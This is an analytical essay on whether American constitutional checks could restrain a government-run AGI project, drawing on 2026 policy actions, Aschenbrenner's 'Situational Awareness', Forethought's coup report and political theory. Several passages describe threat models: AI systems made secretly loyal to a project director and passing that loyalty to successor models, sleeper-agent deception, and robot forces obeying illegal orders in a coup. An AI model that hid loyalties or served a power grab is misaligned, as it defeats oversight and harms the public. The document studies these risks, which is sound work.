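# Could existing constitutional checks contain a state AGI project?

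## State AGI projects and the checks on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In a state AGI project, a national government directs the building or use of AGI, whether it owns the laboratory, contracts with it or compels it by law.

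Governments need many people to run armies, prisons, tax offices and spy agencies, and AGI could do much of that work. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, expects AGI to rival or exceed people at virtually every task of governing, from policy analysis to law enforcement, and to let a government sift nearly limitless surveillance data. The group also expects AGI to improve public services, but worries about its use by a government that nobody can hold to account.

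A constitutional check is an institution or rule that lets someone outside the executive's control stop, slow, expose or punish what the executive does. Some writers hold that democracies' existing checks would restrain a government with AGI. Others reply that these checks work because governments need people, and that AGI would end that need. Most of the debate concerns the United States, where the leading AI companies are based.

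### Which kinds of project exist in December 2026

A state AGI project could be a nationalised laboratory, a consortium of contractors, or privileged government access to models that private companies build. The United States has privileged access and a growing set of contracts, but it has not nationalised a laboratory or announced a consortium to build AGI.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the government would end up running one. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examined a single project under direct federal control and pointed out that the government might not need to seize AI companies to create it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president control the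 distribution of scarce supplies and compel companies to accept contracts for the national defence. A president who used it to corner the supply of computing power could make large training runs impossible outside the government's project, while the companies stayed private in name. Whether the Act permits this is contested, especially without the agreement of Congress or the courts.

The US government has not nationalized the AI companies. Ackerman (2026) was still arguing for it on 30 October 2026 in an opinion column, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Talk of partial ownership went further. President Trump said in June that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a government stake of five per cent in each leading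 AI company, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A stake of that size does not ordinarily let the holder direct a company's research.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay" and from several vendors. Agencies may also develop AI internally where a commercial product will not do. The Department of Energy is to build national security uses of AI through a programme called the Genesis Mission, and officials are to plan new high-security computing facilities. Contracts must ensure that no company can block or disable a system on which the government's personnel depend, or materially change it without the government's approval. These measures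 fall short of a consortium with AGI as its goal, and the memorandum never uses the word AGI. But it also called for a classified annex within 90 days, so the government could have larger plans that are not public.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up privileged government access to some AI models. Under the order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), several agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking and related work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Frontier models are the most capable of their day. Developers that take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which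 the government helps to choose. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's lead over these partners, so its lead over the general public can be longer.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a civilian standards agency access to their major models before and after release. The order added a role for the NSA and gave the government a say over who gets access next.

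The scheme is voluntary on paper, and the order expressly authorises no mandatory licence. OpenAI promised within days to comply, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. Later events made the word "voluntary" hard to take at face value. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said it did so at the government's request. The Center for American Progress (2026) sets out this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and concludes that the administration has done so. The Center is a liberal think tank and a harsh critic of Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (2026) published much the same judgement in June,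 in *What Should Be Done*. In CNBC's July report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration approves releases, while two unnamed people said that officials now decided which companies got the newest models. OpenAI's own statement is the best evidence here. It describes a request, but OpenAI had good reason to agree to one, having just seen the public lose access to a rival's models.

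How the scheme works in detail is a secret. The administration finished the framework in August and had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, complained that outsiders still could not tell which models it covered. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two are one critic's view.)

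The government also did not act in unison. In June, CISA, the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, received a version of Mythos but no clear guidance from the White House, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The same month, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the NSA had lost access to a model because Anthropic and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) had fallen out over contract terms. By late August, the NSA wanted access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

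### Who inside the government gets to use it

The economist Tyler Cowen raised this problem in April 2023 in *AGI and the division of powers within government*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen imagined an AI well short of superintelligence that could still judge policies better than human analysts, devise the most effective election campaigns and write better Supreme Court opinions. He expected few political difficulties if everyone could use it, but if cost or national security restricted access, somebody would have to decide who got it. Most of the post consists of questions about that decision, which Cowen left unanswered. He asked whether any member of the House of Representatives could put questions to the AI, and whether the president could call it a weapon, use it at will and veto everyone else's access. He also asked whether the president's election rival would get access,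 whether the chair of the Federal Reserve would and, if so, whether the staff would too, and what would happen with state governors or the opposition party in Britain.

The 2026 order settles a few of these questions. It puts executive agencies first. State and local authorities may receive cybersecurity tools through CISA, including covered models "where appropriate", so the scheme at least includes governors. The order makes no provision for Congress, the courts or an opposition candidate. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical that Cowen would recognise, in which an administration uses secret rules to name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and leaves out the Democratic one. There is no sign that any administration has done this, but outsiders would struggle to find out if one had.

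The allocation affects oversight as well as campaign advantage, because the people who are supposed to check the executive will have to understand what its AI systems are doing, possibly with weaker tools. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, observes that legislatures often lack access and capacity. AI companies are poorly placed to help because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data on how agencies use their models.

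### Misuse and technical safety

People often conflate two worries about a state AGI project. One is that those in charge will misuse the AI, for example to spy on opponents, rig an election or stay in office by force. The other is that the AI will not do what they intend and they will lose control of it.

Hastings-Woodhouse is mainly concerned with loss of control, which calls for different remedies because judges and voters can do little to help decide whether a particular model is safe to train. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, each time the computing power used for a model grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. Work would stop if risk reached agreed thresholds. An expert board with legal authority from Congress would approve or refuse the training of new models.

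A project could pass all of those tests and still be disastrous for self-government. In Forethought's words, "even a perfectly aligned AI loyally serving a coup-staging principal is catastrophic", where "aligned" means that the AI does as its user intends. A project could also obey every court and committee and still build something that nobody can control. Some measures, most obviously whistleblower protection, help with both problems, and Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a plan for power grabs from within. But whether constitutional checks could contain a state AGI project is a question about misuse, so evidence about technical safety does not answer it.

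Misuse is more serious if the project succeeds. In his June memorandum, Trump called for a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. A decisive military advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat any rival force with acceptable losses, would work against anyone at home who might resist as well as against foreign armies.

### Six checks

The usual list of restraints on an American president has five entries, and Congress makes a sixth.

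Courts can declare an executive act unlawful and issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. But neither Trump's order nor the memorandum creates any right that a private person can enforce, so someone harmed by an agency's use of its early access would have to sue under a statute or the Constitution.

Elections let voters remove a president, or take Congress away from the president's party, on dates that the president has no power to change.

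Under federalism, the states keep their own police, courts and tax revenue, and they run elections, including federal ones. The Supreme Court's anti-commandeering doctrine bars the federal government from ordering state officials to carry out federal programmes.

The press can publish what the executive wants to hide, and the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to stop publication in advance.

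Bureaucratic fragmentation is the spread of executive power across many agencies, each with its own statutes, lawyers and budget, so that one agency can delay or refuse another's requests. The unitary executive doctrine conflicts with this arrangement because it holds that the president must control everyone who exercises executive power.

Congress can refuse funds, call witnesses, subpoena documents and, at the extreme, impeach and remove a president. Its control of funding already affects the 2026 order, which relies on existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for 2027 funding for the AI security clearinghouse that the order requires it to set up.

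### From the judge to the database

Each of these checks has a formal power, meaning its legal authority. Each also depends on human cooperation, because an order or ruling has no effect without the acts of officials, soldiers, jurors, voters, workers or suppliers.

Suppose an agency feeds tax records into an AI system to pick out the president's critics for audit, and some of them sue. A federal judge finds the practice unlawful and signs an injunction giving the agency until Friday to stop. The transfers continue until someone with the right password cancels the account through which the records flow. A clerk enters the order on the docket, and the court's filing system sends it to the Justice Department lawyer defending the case. The lawyer explains it to the agency's general counsel, who writes to the head of the data office, who tells a database administrator to cancel the account.

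The judge can hold officials who defy an injunction in contempt of court, and can fine or jail them. But even then the judge depends on marshals to make the arrest, and they belong to the Justice Department and answer to the attorney general, whom the president can dismiss.

If an AI agent replaced the administrator and took instructions only from the head of the agency, the injunction would have the same legal force and bind the same officials, but there would no longer be a person who could read it, worry about contempt and cancel the account. This is substitution, in which AI does work that a government previously had to get from people who could refuse. Forethought fears it on a much larger scale. As an example of what could be lost, it cites South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, when various commanders refused orders and, in its judgement, probably prevented something worse. Substitution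 could also remove the ordinary delays of a large bureaucracy, which is slow even when everyone in it is willing.

Replacing people with AI agents need not favour the executive. An agent designed differently would read the injunction and cancel the account itself, whatever the head of the agency wanted. Some researchers use the term "law-following AI" for AI built to refuse illegal instructions, even from its rightful user. Forethought also points out that AI systems leave records of what they do, which in principle makes them easier to audit than people. Much therefore depends on what governments ask their suppliers to build. The White House memorandum calls for systems that comply with applicable laws and are "steerable", meaning that their internal behaviour can be shaped towards given objectives, but it has no rule for illegal objectives.

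## The argument that existing checks would hold, and the main reply

Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast a government-run project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the approach of AGI published in June 2024. One of them, *IV. The Project*, contains probably the best-known argument that a government could hold superintelligence and remain a constitutional government. The argument takes up about a paragraph, but Aschenbrenner defended it at more length in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview of about four and a half hours. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, disputed most of the argument.

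### Aschenbrenner's argument

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. American institutions have restrained the government for more than two hundred years, through several technological revolutions. Aschenbrenner means the Constitution, laws and courts, but also norms, such as the readiness of generals to refuse illegal orders.
2. The armed forces could already kill almost every civilian in the United States, or seize power, and they do not.
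3. Superintelligence will be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon in existence, and somebody will command it. If the government does not, the heads of one, two or three companies will.
4. The special arrangements that AI laboratories made to govern themselves collapsed the first time anyone tested them.
5. So a government project would put superintelligence under better checks than private laboratories could.

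Aschenbrenner calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-lasting institutions more than newly designed ones. The laboratory he means is presumably OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week.

The conclusion that the state would be safer than private chief executives does not show that the state would be safe. If, to use invented figures, a race between companies had a one in three chance of ending in dictatorship and a government project had a one in six chance, the conclusion would be true, but the government project would still be very dangerous.

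Aschenbrenner claims little beyond the comparison. He describes his main claim as a prediction, not a recommendation, and he told Patel that he had "very mixed feelings" about whether a government project was good. He also concedes that hardly anyone has worked out how checks and balances inside such a project would work. He suggests several additional checks. The Senate should confirm the project's key officials, because Congress and even the vice-president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project. Allied countries should join and so gain some say, and the AI systems themselves should follow the Constitution.

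Other supporters of a national project trust existing checks less. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this", and the country needs something like the nuclear chain of command to stop any one person or group from using the technology unchecked.

The comparison also leaves out some options. Patel preferred several competing companies, with the government helping protect them from spies and having a say before each large training run. That is closer to the American arrangement of December 2026 than Aschenbrenner's merged national effort is. Patel added that nationalisation is hard to undo, which is a reason to wait until the danger is clearer. Aschenbrenner replied that the government would wait anyway and would probably move too late.

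Patel and Aschenbrenner also disagreed about how much the survival of American institutions for two centuries proves. Patel argued that the institutions had nearly broken several times, and that eighty years without a nuclear war do not show that the risk was ever low. Aschenbrenner answered that the institutions had at least not broken the first time anyone tested them. That is a fair point in a comparison with OpenAI's board. But a long record is a good guide only to similar cases, and so far the government has always needed the cooperation of many people to do what it wanted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this objection in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, writing that superintelligence "quite obviously invalidates that test". He asked whether members of Congress or judges would hold the keys to the system and, if not, how they were supposed to check anything.

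Judges have never had the power to enforce their rulings themselves. For two centuries they have relied on other people to obey them. Whether this would still work with a state AGI project depends on whether those expected to obey are people or AI systems.

### Slow adoption

Another reason for calm is that this may all happen slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will spread through society much as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide talk based on their joint paper, Narayanan said the transformative effects would arrive "over decades." In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they explain that new abilities take time to affect the economy because of what they call speed limits: companies have to build products, organisations have to change how they work,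 and everyone has to deal with regulators. To address the dangers, they recommend resilience, which means spreading defences across society rather than relying on a single chokepoint.

Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument about jobs and the economy, but it extends easily to constitutional checks. Suppose a prison service wants to replace its guards with machines. Someone has to design the machines, a legislature has to pay for them, the service has to rewrite its procedures, and the guards' union will probably sue. If that takes fifteen years, there will be at least seven congressional elections in that time, and someone can object at each stage.

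The weakness of this argument is that a government can reduce its own delays in adopting AI. The White House tried to do this for the military and the intelligence agencies in a June memorandum, though parts of the NSA lost access to a model that same month because of a contract dispute. Still, a president who wants AI in a particular agency can speed up its adoption in ways that a firm selling accounting software cannot.

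Slowness also helps only if people use the time. A legislature might approve each batch of prison machines because they cost less and no guard gets hurt, without ever voting on whether prisons should depend on people who can refuse orders. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a published reply, makes the general point that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor do not promise that institutions will cope, either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they accept that policymakers "will have to react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts", though most people do not think of Congress as nimble.

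Farrell and Shalizi (2026) agree with them that writers on AGI give up on institutions too easily. *AI as Social Technology* complains that such writers treat AGI as a universal solvent in which human institutions simply disappear. Its example is an enthusiast, the investor Marc Andreessen, but the complaint also fits some of the pessimists. A court that has lost half its power is still a court, and it matters which powers it has lost.

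### Politics where law is weak

Unlike Aschenbrenner, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have little faith in courts, laws or the Constitution, but they still do not expect a dictatorship. Vermeule summarised their book *The Executive Unbound* in a short 2011 article, *The Constitution in 2020*. He argued that Congress hands the president broad powers in vague statutes because policy now has to change so fast, and that Congress and the courts then "carp from the sidelines" but mostly defer. In their view, public opinion holds the president back. Vermeule told Seth Stern (2011), in an interview for Harvard Law School's magazine, that modern presidents are "slaves to opinion polls", partly because of the next election and partly because they care about their legacy.

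Vermeule gives two further grounds for confidence. First, big government helps create a large class of secure, educated people who have the time to watch the executive and the money to support those who sue it. Second, according to the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his collaborators, no democracy has ever slid into authoritarianism once average income passed about $6,000 a head in 1995 dollars. Weimar Germany was below that level, while the United States is far above it. Law & Liberty's review of the book quotes Posner and Vermeule's view that the executive is "in some ways more constrained than ever before".

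If they are right, many of the institutions Aschenbrenner lists would not act as real checks. The two arguments therefore do not simply reinforce each other, although a defender of the existing checks could say that only one of them has to be right.

Vermeule bases his picture of the presidency on the historian Macaulay's account of the Tudor monarchs, who faced feeble legal checks but strong "natural" ones. They knew that if they pushed the nation too far, it would rebel and they would lose. But Macaulay was contrasting the Tudors with the Roman emperors, who could rule as despots because they had "a great standing army". The natural check on the Tudors was strong partly because they had no such force. An army of machines that obeyed one person, whatever the public thought, would put a president in the emperors' position. Vermeule answers the comparison by saying that presidents, unlike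 Tudors or Caesars, have to win elections, so his argument depends heavily on elections.

Recent evidence on whether public opinion restrains presidents is mixed. Kriner (2026), a political scientist at Cornell, examined President Trump's refusals to spend money that Congress had appropriated and the tariffs he imposed without Congress. The public widely opposed these moves, and Kriner finds clear violations of statute, yet Congress offered little resistance. This supports Posner and Vermeule's view, published fifteen years earlier, that Congress is a weak check on the president. But the president went ahead despite public opposition, which counts against their claim that public opinion restrains presidents. However, Kriner published in April 2026, before that November's congressional elections, which were voters' main chance to react.

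Congress also sometimes constrains the executive in a crisis. Aziz Huq's review of the book, *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, opens in the White House on 25 September 2008, during the banking crisis, when the administration was trying to get a rescue plan through Congress. Four days later the House voted the plan down, and the administration had to accept changes before Congress passed it.

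Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, has more confidence in the law. In *Power and Constraint*, Goldsmith (2012) describes how congressional committees, government lawyers, courts and the media enforce thousands of barely visible legal and political constraints. He concludes that the presidency after the attacks of September 2001 was both more powerful and more accountable than ever. He calls this the "presidential synopticon", which Kirkus Reviews explains as many watchers, including inspectors general and human-rights activists, all looking at one office. As Harvard Law School's *A Harmonious System of Mutual Frustration* recounts, Goldsmith correctly predicted in the spring of 2008 that the next president, even Barack Obama, would keep Bush's counterterrorism policies, because many of them had already changed to satisfy Congress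 and the courts. Vermeule thinks the courts got too much credit for their role in those years. After the Supreme Court let prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention, he told Stern, judges did "surprisingly little" to oversee it.

Goldsmith's watchers need something to watch. They work from memos that a committee can subpoena, from officials who talk to reporters, and from government lawyers who have to approve a policy before it starts. The records that AI systems leave will help only if outsiders are allowed to read them. (Goldsmith and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein took up what AI does to the executive branch in 2025.)

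### From advantage abroad to control at home

None of these writers deals with what happens if the project works. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from that possibility. They first grant the main reason for having a project, which is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage.

Aschenbrenner makes that case in another essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, using the 1991 Gulf War as his example. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but a coalition with technology twenty or thirty years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to matter as much as the coalition's technological lead did.

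Katzke and Futerman do not say whether this is true, but they say it would require a leap in military power too sudden for rivals to match and the ability to defeat a nuclear deterrent. They argue that if it is true, the few people in control of the system, whether they run a company, the project or part of the national security establishment, "would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the US". A successful coup would become far more likely, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of those few people. A race would make this worse because the builders would have to work fast, in secret and without consulting the public. They conclude that the United States and China should agree not to race.

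This is a good reply to anyone who wants the weapon and relies on the old checks, but it doesn't establish that a weapon that can beat armies can also be used to rule people. For four years after 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but they didn't help President Truman against Congress, which overrode his veto of a law restricting trade unions in 1947. The Gulf War also gives the argument little support, because the coalition destroyed Saddam Hussein's army but left him in power. In 2003, American troops reached Baghdad and took it in about three weeks, then spent years failing to control the country.

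Patel made a similar point when Aschenbrenner remarked that the government could crush citizens armed with rifles. Patel said that would be hard, which was why the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan had been hard. Aschenbrenner replied that the government "could just nuke the whole country", but that would leave no country to govern. A reader's comment under *On Dwarksh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the copy of Mowshowitz's post on the forum LessWrong, uses this point against Aschenbrenner's comparison with nuclear weapons. It argues that a ruler cannot create the society he wants by bombing it, whereas an obedient superintelligence could work out how to create that society and then do so.

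The troops in Baghdad had enough firepower, but holding a country also takes large numbers of police, informers, clerks and jailers, working for years. Katzke and Futerman's inference therefore needs the extra premise that an AI that can defeat armies can also do this work. Aschenbrenner provides that premise in *The Free World Must Prevail*, where he describes a dictator with millions of robotic police, AI systems that assess every citizen for dissent, and armed forces "programmed to be perfectly obedient". Such a dictator would no longer need to fear coups or uprisings. Aschenbrenner is writing about authoritarian states, above all China, but such machines would work just as well for an elected president. He says that anyone who held this power would find it hard to resist using it, and he puts his hope in "the wisdom of the Framers".

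The inference also depends on only a few people controlling the advantage. If using the system domestically requires the agreement of a hundred people in five agencies, no individual has a decisive advantage, even though the United States does.

A government also may not need the military advantage to control its own citizens. It has no nuclear deterrent to overcome at home, and it already has the police and the tax records. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a blog post from March 2026, points out that a state with a monopoly on violence can turn AI on its own citizens without new hardware or AI as intelligent as a Nobel laureate. Military advantage abroad therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary for control at home, and it matters more who does the government's ordinary work.

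### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators rely on other people. It describes three ways AI could change that. All three need AI much more capable than what existed at the time, though the report notes that many researchers thought such AI plausible within five or ten years.

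A leader could staff an institution with AI systems that are loyal to one person. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect this by default, because there will be pressure to make government AI obey the law, but they worry that this pressure might fail. In one of their examples, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders. The makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but in the hurry nobody settles which comes first. The robots will therefore follow some illegal orders, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army signed the contract.

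The next danger is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but secretly serves someone else. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until they can act on them, but the paper judged in 2025 that such deception was crude and easy to spot. The paper's concern is a laboratory that has automated its own research. Its chief executive could tell the AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, which would do the same to its successors, until one of them ended up in military equipment. No human employee would have to know. Auditors might miss it because their own AI was weaker, or because the company would not show them the training data.

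Finally, a few people could have abilities that nobody else has. The authors estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system. If only two or three people can use those copies for weapons design, hacking and political strategy, their opponents have nothing comparable. Outsiders might not notice, since laboratories use new models internally for months before releasing them.

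This complicates Aschenbrenner's choice between the state and the chief executives. He expects a joint venture between laboratories, cloud companies and the government, so the executives he distrusts would still be involved and would now have military customers. Davidson and his co-authors imagine such a venture, a federal "Project Prometheus" whose director makes every new model secretly loyal to himself and eventually surrounds the White House with the army's robots.

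They also argue that an army can become dangerous before it is fully automated. Coups have succeeded "with just a few battalions", they write, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But by their own account, coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A president with three battalions of robots would still face a large human army that had to decide whether to stand aside. Partial automation weakens the check that soldiers provide, but how much depends on whether the robots can win before the rest of the army decides.

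### Erosion without a coup

Power could also concentrate without fighting. Political scientists call it backsliding when an elected leader works within the political system to remove the checks on his own power. Davidson and his co-authors give several reasons why AI would make this easier.

Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use them fully, and selectively. The March 2026 blog post gives the example of AI replacing the workforce of the Internal Revenue Service, which collects federal taxes. The agency's leaders could then open investigations into their political enemies on a large scale. The AI systems might not object, even if each was well designed and law-abiding, because none would know why the person it was investigating had been chosen. A human auditor could read the news after work and notice that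 every name that week belonged to a critic of the president. An AI agent that runs only for the length of its task would have no chance to find this out.

I find this more troubling than the robot army, and it requires less capable AI. According to the same post, current models can do, or can nearly do, many of the agency's jobs. An audit is also legal if the reason for it is legal, so a court would have little to object to unless someone could prove how the agency chose its targets.

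Governments that get their revenue from oil tend to be less accountable than those that get it from taxing their citizens, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Davidson and his co-authors expect something similar if most revenue comes from taxing a few AI projects. This bears on Vermeule's income threshold, because the democracies behind that finding were mostly rich through their citizens' work, while a government with AI revenue could be rich without depending on that work. Patel pressed Aschenbrenner on the same point, asking why a project that already had robot factories would trade with anybody outside it. Aschenbrenner answered that he did not know, and that it would be "rough".

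The paper's fullest example of erosion is less convincing. In it, a head of state centralises AI development, wins landslides with perfectly judged campaign messages, prosecutes opponents selectively, stages a cyberattack and blames it on a foreign power, takes emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature. Much of the story depends on the landslides, which would require both that AI could sway voters on that scale and that the opposition had nothing nearly as good.

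### Objections and answers

Aschenbrenner's answer to such fears is to build AI systems that follow the Constitution, just as generals must refuse unlawful orders. Mowshowitz replied "No, just no" without giving an argument. *AI-Enabled Coups* gives some reasons for doubt. Laws are often vague, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal. A system may not know enough to tell whether an order is legal, as in the tax example, and a leader with good AI advisers could craft a justification that it would accept. Davidson and his co-authors still put law-following AI among their main recommendations. They see these problems as reasons to start on the rules early and to add other protections, such as buying military AI from several suppliers and making sure that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup.

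An obvious objection is that a leader bent on seizing power would remove such protections. The authors concede that the risk is real and give three answers. First, some protections are hard for one person to remove, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Second, many leaders would take power if it were easy but would not spend years removing the protections first. Third, since nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, everybody has some interest in making it impossible.

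The point about suppliers looks weaker than it did in 2025, now that the White House insists on contracts that leave companies no power to switch a system off. A government may be unable to change a contract on its own, but a large enough customer can set its terms. The point about opportunists is plausible, and it suggests even removable safeguards are worth having. The appeal to common interest is strongest before anyone has a clear lead, and a president who already controls the best systems has much less reason to accept it.

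### The general who refuses

Aschenbrenner gives a good example of a working check: generals who refuse illegal orders. This check depends on people withholding their cooperation. He writes that the US military could seize power if it wanted to, but the military is made up of more than a million people, and a would-be dictator would have to persuade many of them and frighten the rest. Their ability to refuse is a large part of why the government's weapons have not given any president control of the country.

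Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote to his essay that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without the cooperation of employees, "since they'll have been mostly automated by this point". OpenAI's staff could decide who ran the company in 2023 by threatening to quit, but automation would remove that leverage. The same reasoning applies to soldiers, tax officials and prison guards, though Aschenbrenner does not extend it to them.

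He replies that the AI systems would refuse orders in the generals' place. Katzke and Futerman also want systems that would refuse, but doubt that a project built quickly and in secret would produce them. A general can refuse an order even if the president never wanted generals who would, but an AI system will refuse only if the people who build and buy it have arranged for that beforehand. In a state project, those people may answer to the president.

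## Why governments obey constitutional limits

Political writers have long asked why the many obey the few. Most of their answers depend on rulers needing other people, such as soldiers and clerks, whose help AGI might make unnecessary. Some answers don't depend on that need, and if they are right, constitutional limits are more likely to survive AGI.

### Opinion and service

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that the governed are always stronger than their governors because they outnumber them, so governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he meant people's belief that the government is useful to them and has a right to rule. He thought this applied to even the harshest governments. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

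Hume argued that fear cannot replace opinion, because a tyrant is one man and "his bodily force can reach but a small way". Subjects fear the tyrant's guards, but the guards need some other reason to obey him. A ruler with an army of obedient machines could coerce people without anybody's good opinion, so Hume's reason for thinking that every despot needs willing followers would no longer hold.

Hume's argument also implies a weaker limit on rulers than it seems to. Roman emperors depended on the opinion of their guards, yet several emperors were brutal. A ruler who needs followers only has to avoid what they won't tolerate, which may be very little.

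In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in about 1552, Étienne de La Boétie argued that people could bring down a tyrant simply by ceasing to serve him, because he "has no other power than the power they give him". In his account, they go on serving because so many of them profit. Four or five favourites keep the country in bondage for the tyrant. Six hundred people profit under those favourites, and they promote six thousand more to govern provinces and handle money. The chain continues down until millions have some stake in the regime.

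La Boétie's six thousand officeholders serve the tyrant for their positions, so they can't be expected to refuse an order on principle. But because they could refuse, the tyrant has to keep paying them. If AI did their work, he could stop, and they would lose both their share of the plunder and their power to end it. The four or five people at the top would be harder to replace, because somebody has to run the AI. La Boétie thought such people were the real danger to a tyrant. He observed that the Roman emperors' own archers had killed more emperors than they had saved, and that close favourites had murdered many of the others. A favourite with administrator access to the AI might be even more dangerous.

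*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) bases a theory on the size of this inner group. It defines the "winning coalition" as the smallest set of people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. A leader with a small coalition can afford to buy its members individually. A billion dollars comes to $10 million each for a hundred generals and party bosses, but only $10 each for a hundred million voters, so a leader who needs the voters does better to spend the money on something they can all use, such as roads. The theory predicts that if AI shrinks the coalition, government will get worse for everyone outside it, even without a coup. In a democracy, though, the coalition is roughly the number of voters it takes to win, and automating the army would change that number only if a president who had lost an election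 refused to leave.

In *On Violence* (1970), the philosopher Hannah Arendt considered the extreme case. She used "power" for what people can do when they act together, and "violence" for what someone can do with weapons. She thought power was more fundamental, since even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers who will work for him. The one exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor completely and might let one man at a push button destroy anyone he liked. She thought only this could end violence's dependence on power. Arendt gave robot soldiers only one sentence, which concerns destroying people rather than governing them, but she was right that replacing human enforcers could free a ruler from needing their cooperation.

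### Ambition, judgment and parchment

The framers of the American Constitution wanted more protection than the people's power to refuse. Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, called dependence on the people the "primary" control on government but added that experience had taught the need for "auxiliary precautions". The main precaution was rivalry between the branches. Each branch should have a will of its own, and its officials should have the legal means and personal motives to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote. The states would add a second layer of protection by controlling the federal government while it also controlled itself.

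This mechanism can work even if no soldier or clerk refuses an order. It depends on senators, governors and judges who want to keep their own powers, and they would all remain in place if the executive automated its offices. But Madison said the means of defence must be "commensurate to the danger of attack". He expected the main danger to come from the legislature, so he wanted to split it into two chambers and strengthen the executive. If the executive alone had superintelligence, a Congress with its present staff would fall far short of that standard.

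Courts had few means of defending themselves against the other branches from the start. Hamilton (1788) explained in *The Federalist 78* that the executive controls armed force and the legislature controls public money, while the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and depends on the executive even to carry out its rulings. He inferred that courts were the least dangerous branch and that judges needed secure tenure to stand up to the other two. He also expected courts to restrain lawmakers to some extent without issuing any rulings, because lawmakers who expected judges to object would moderate their plans. The essay doesn't explain why an executive would help to enforce a judgment against itself.

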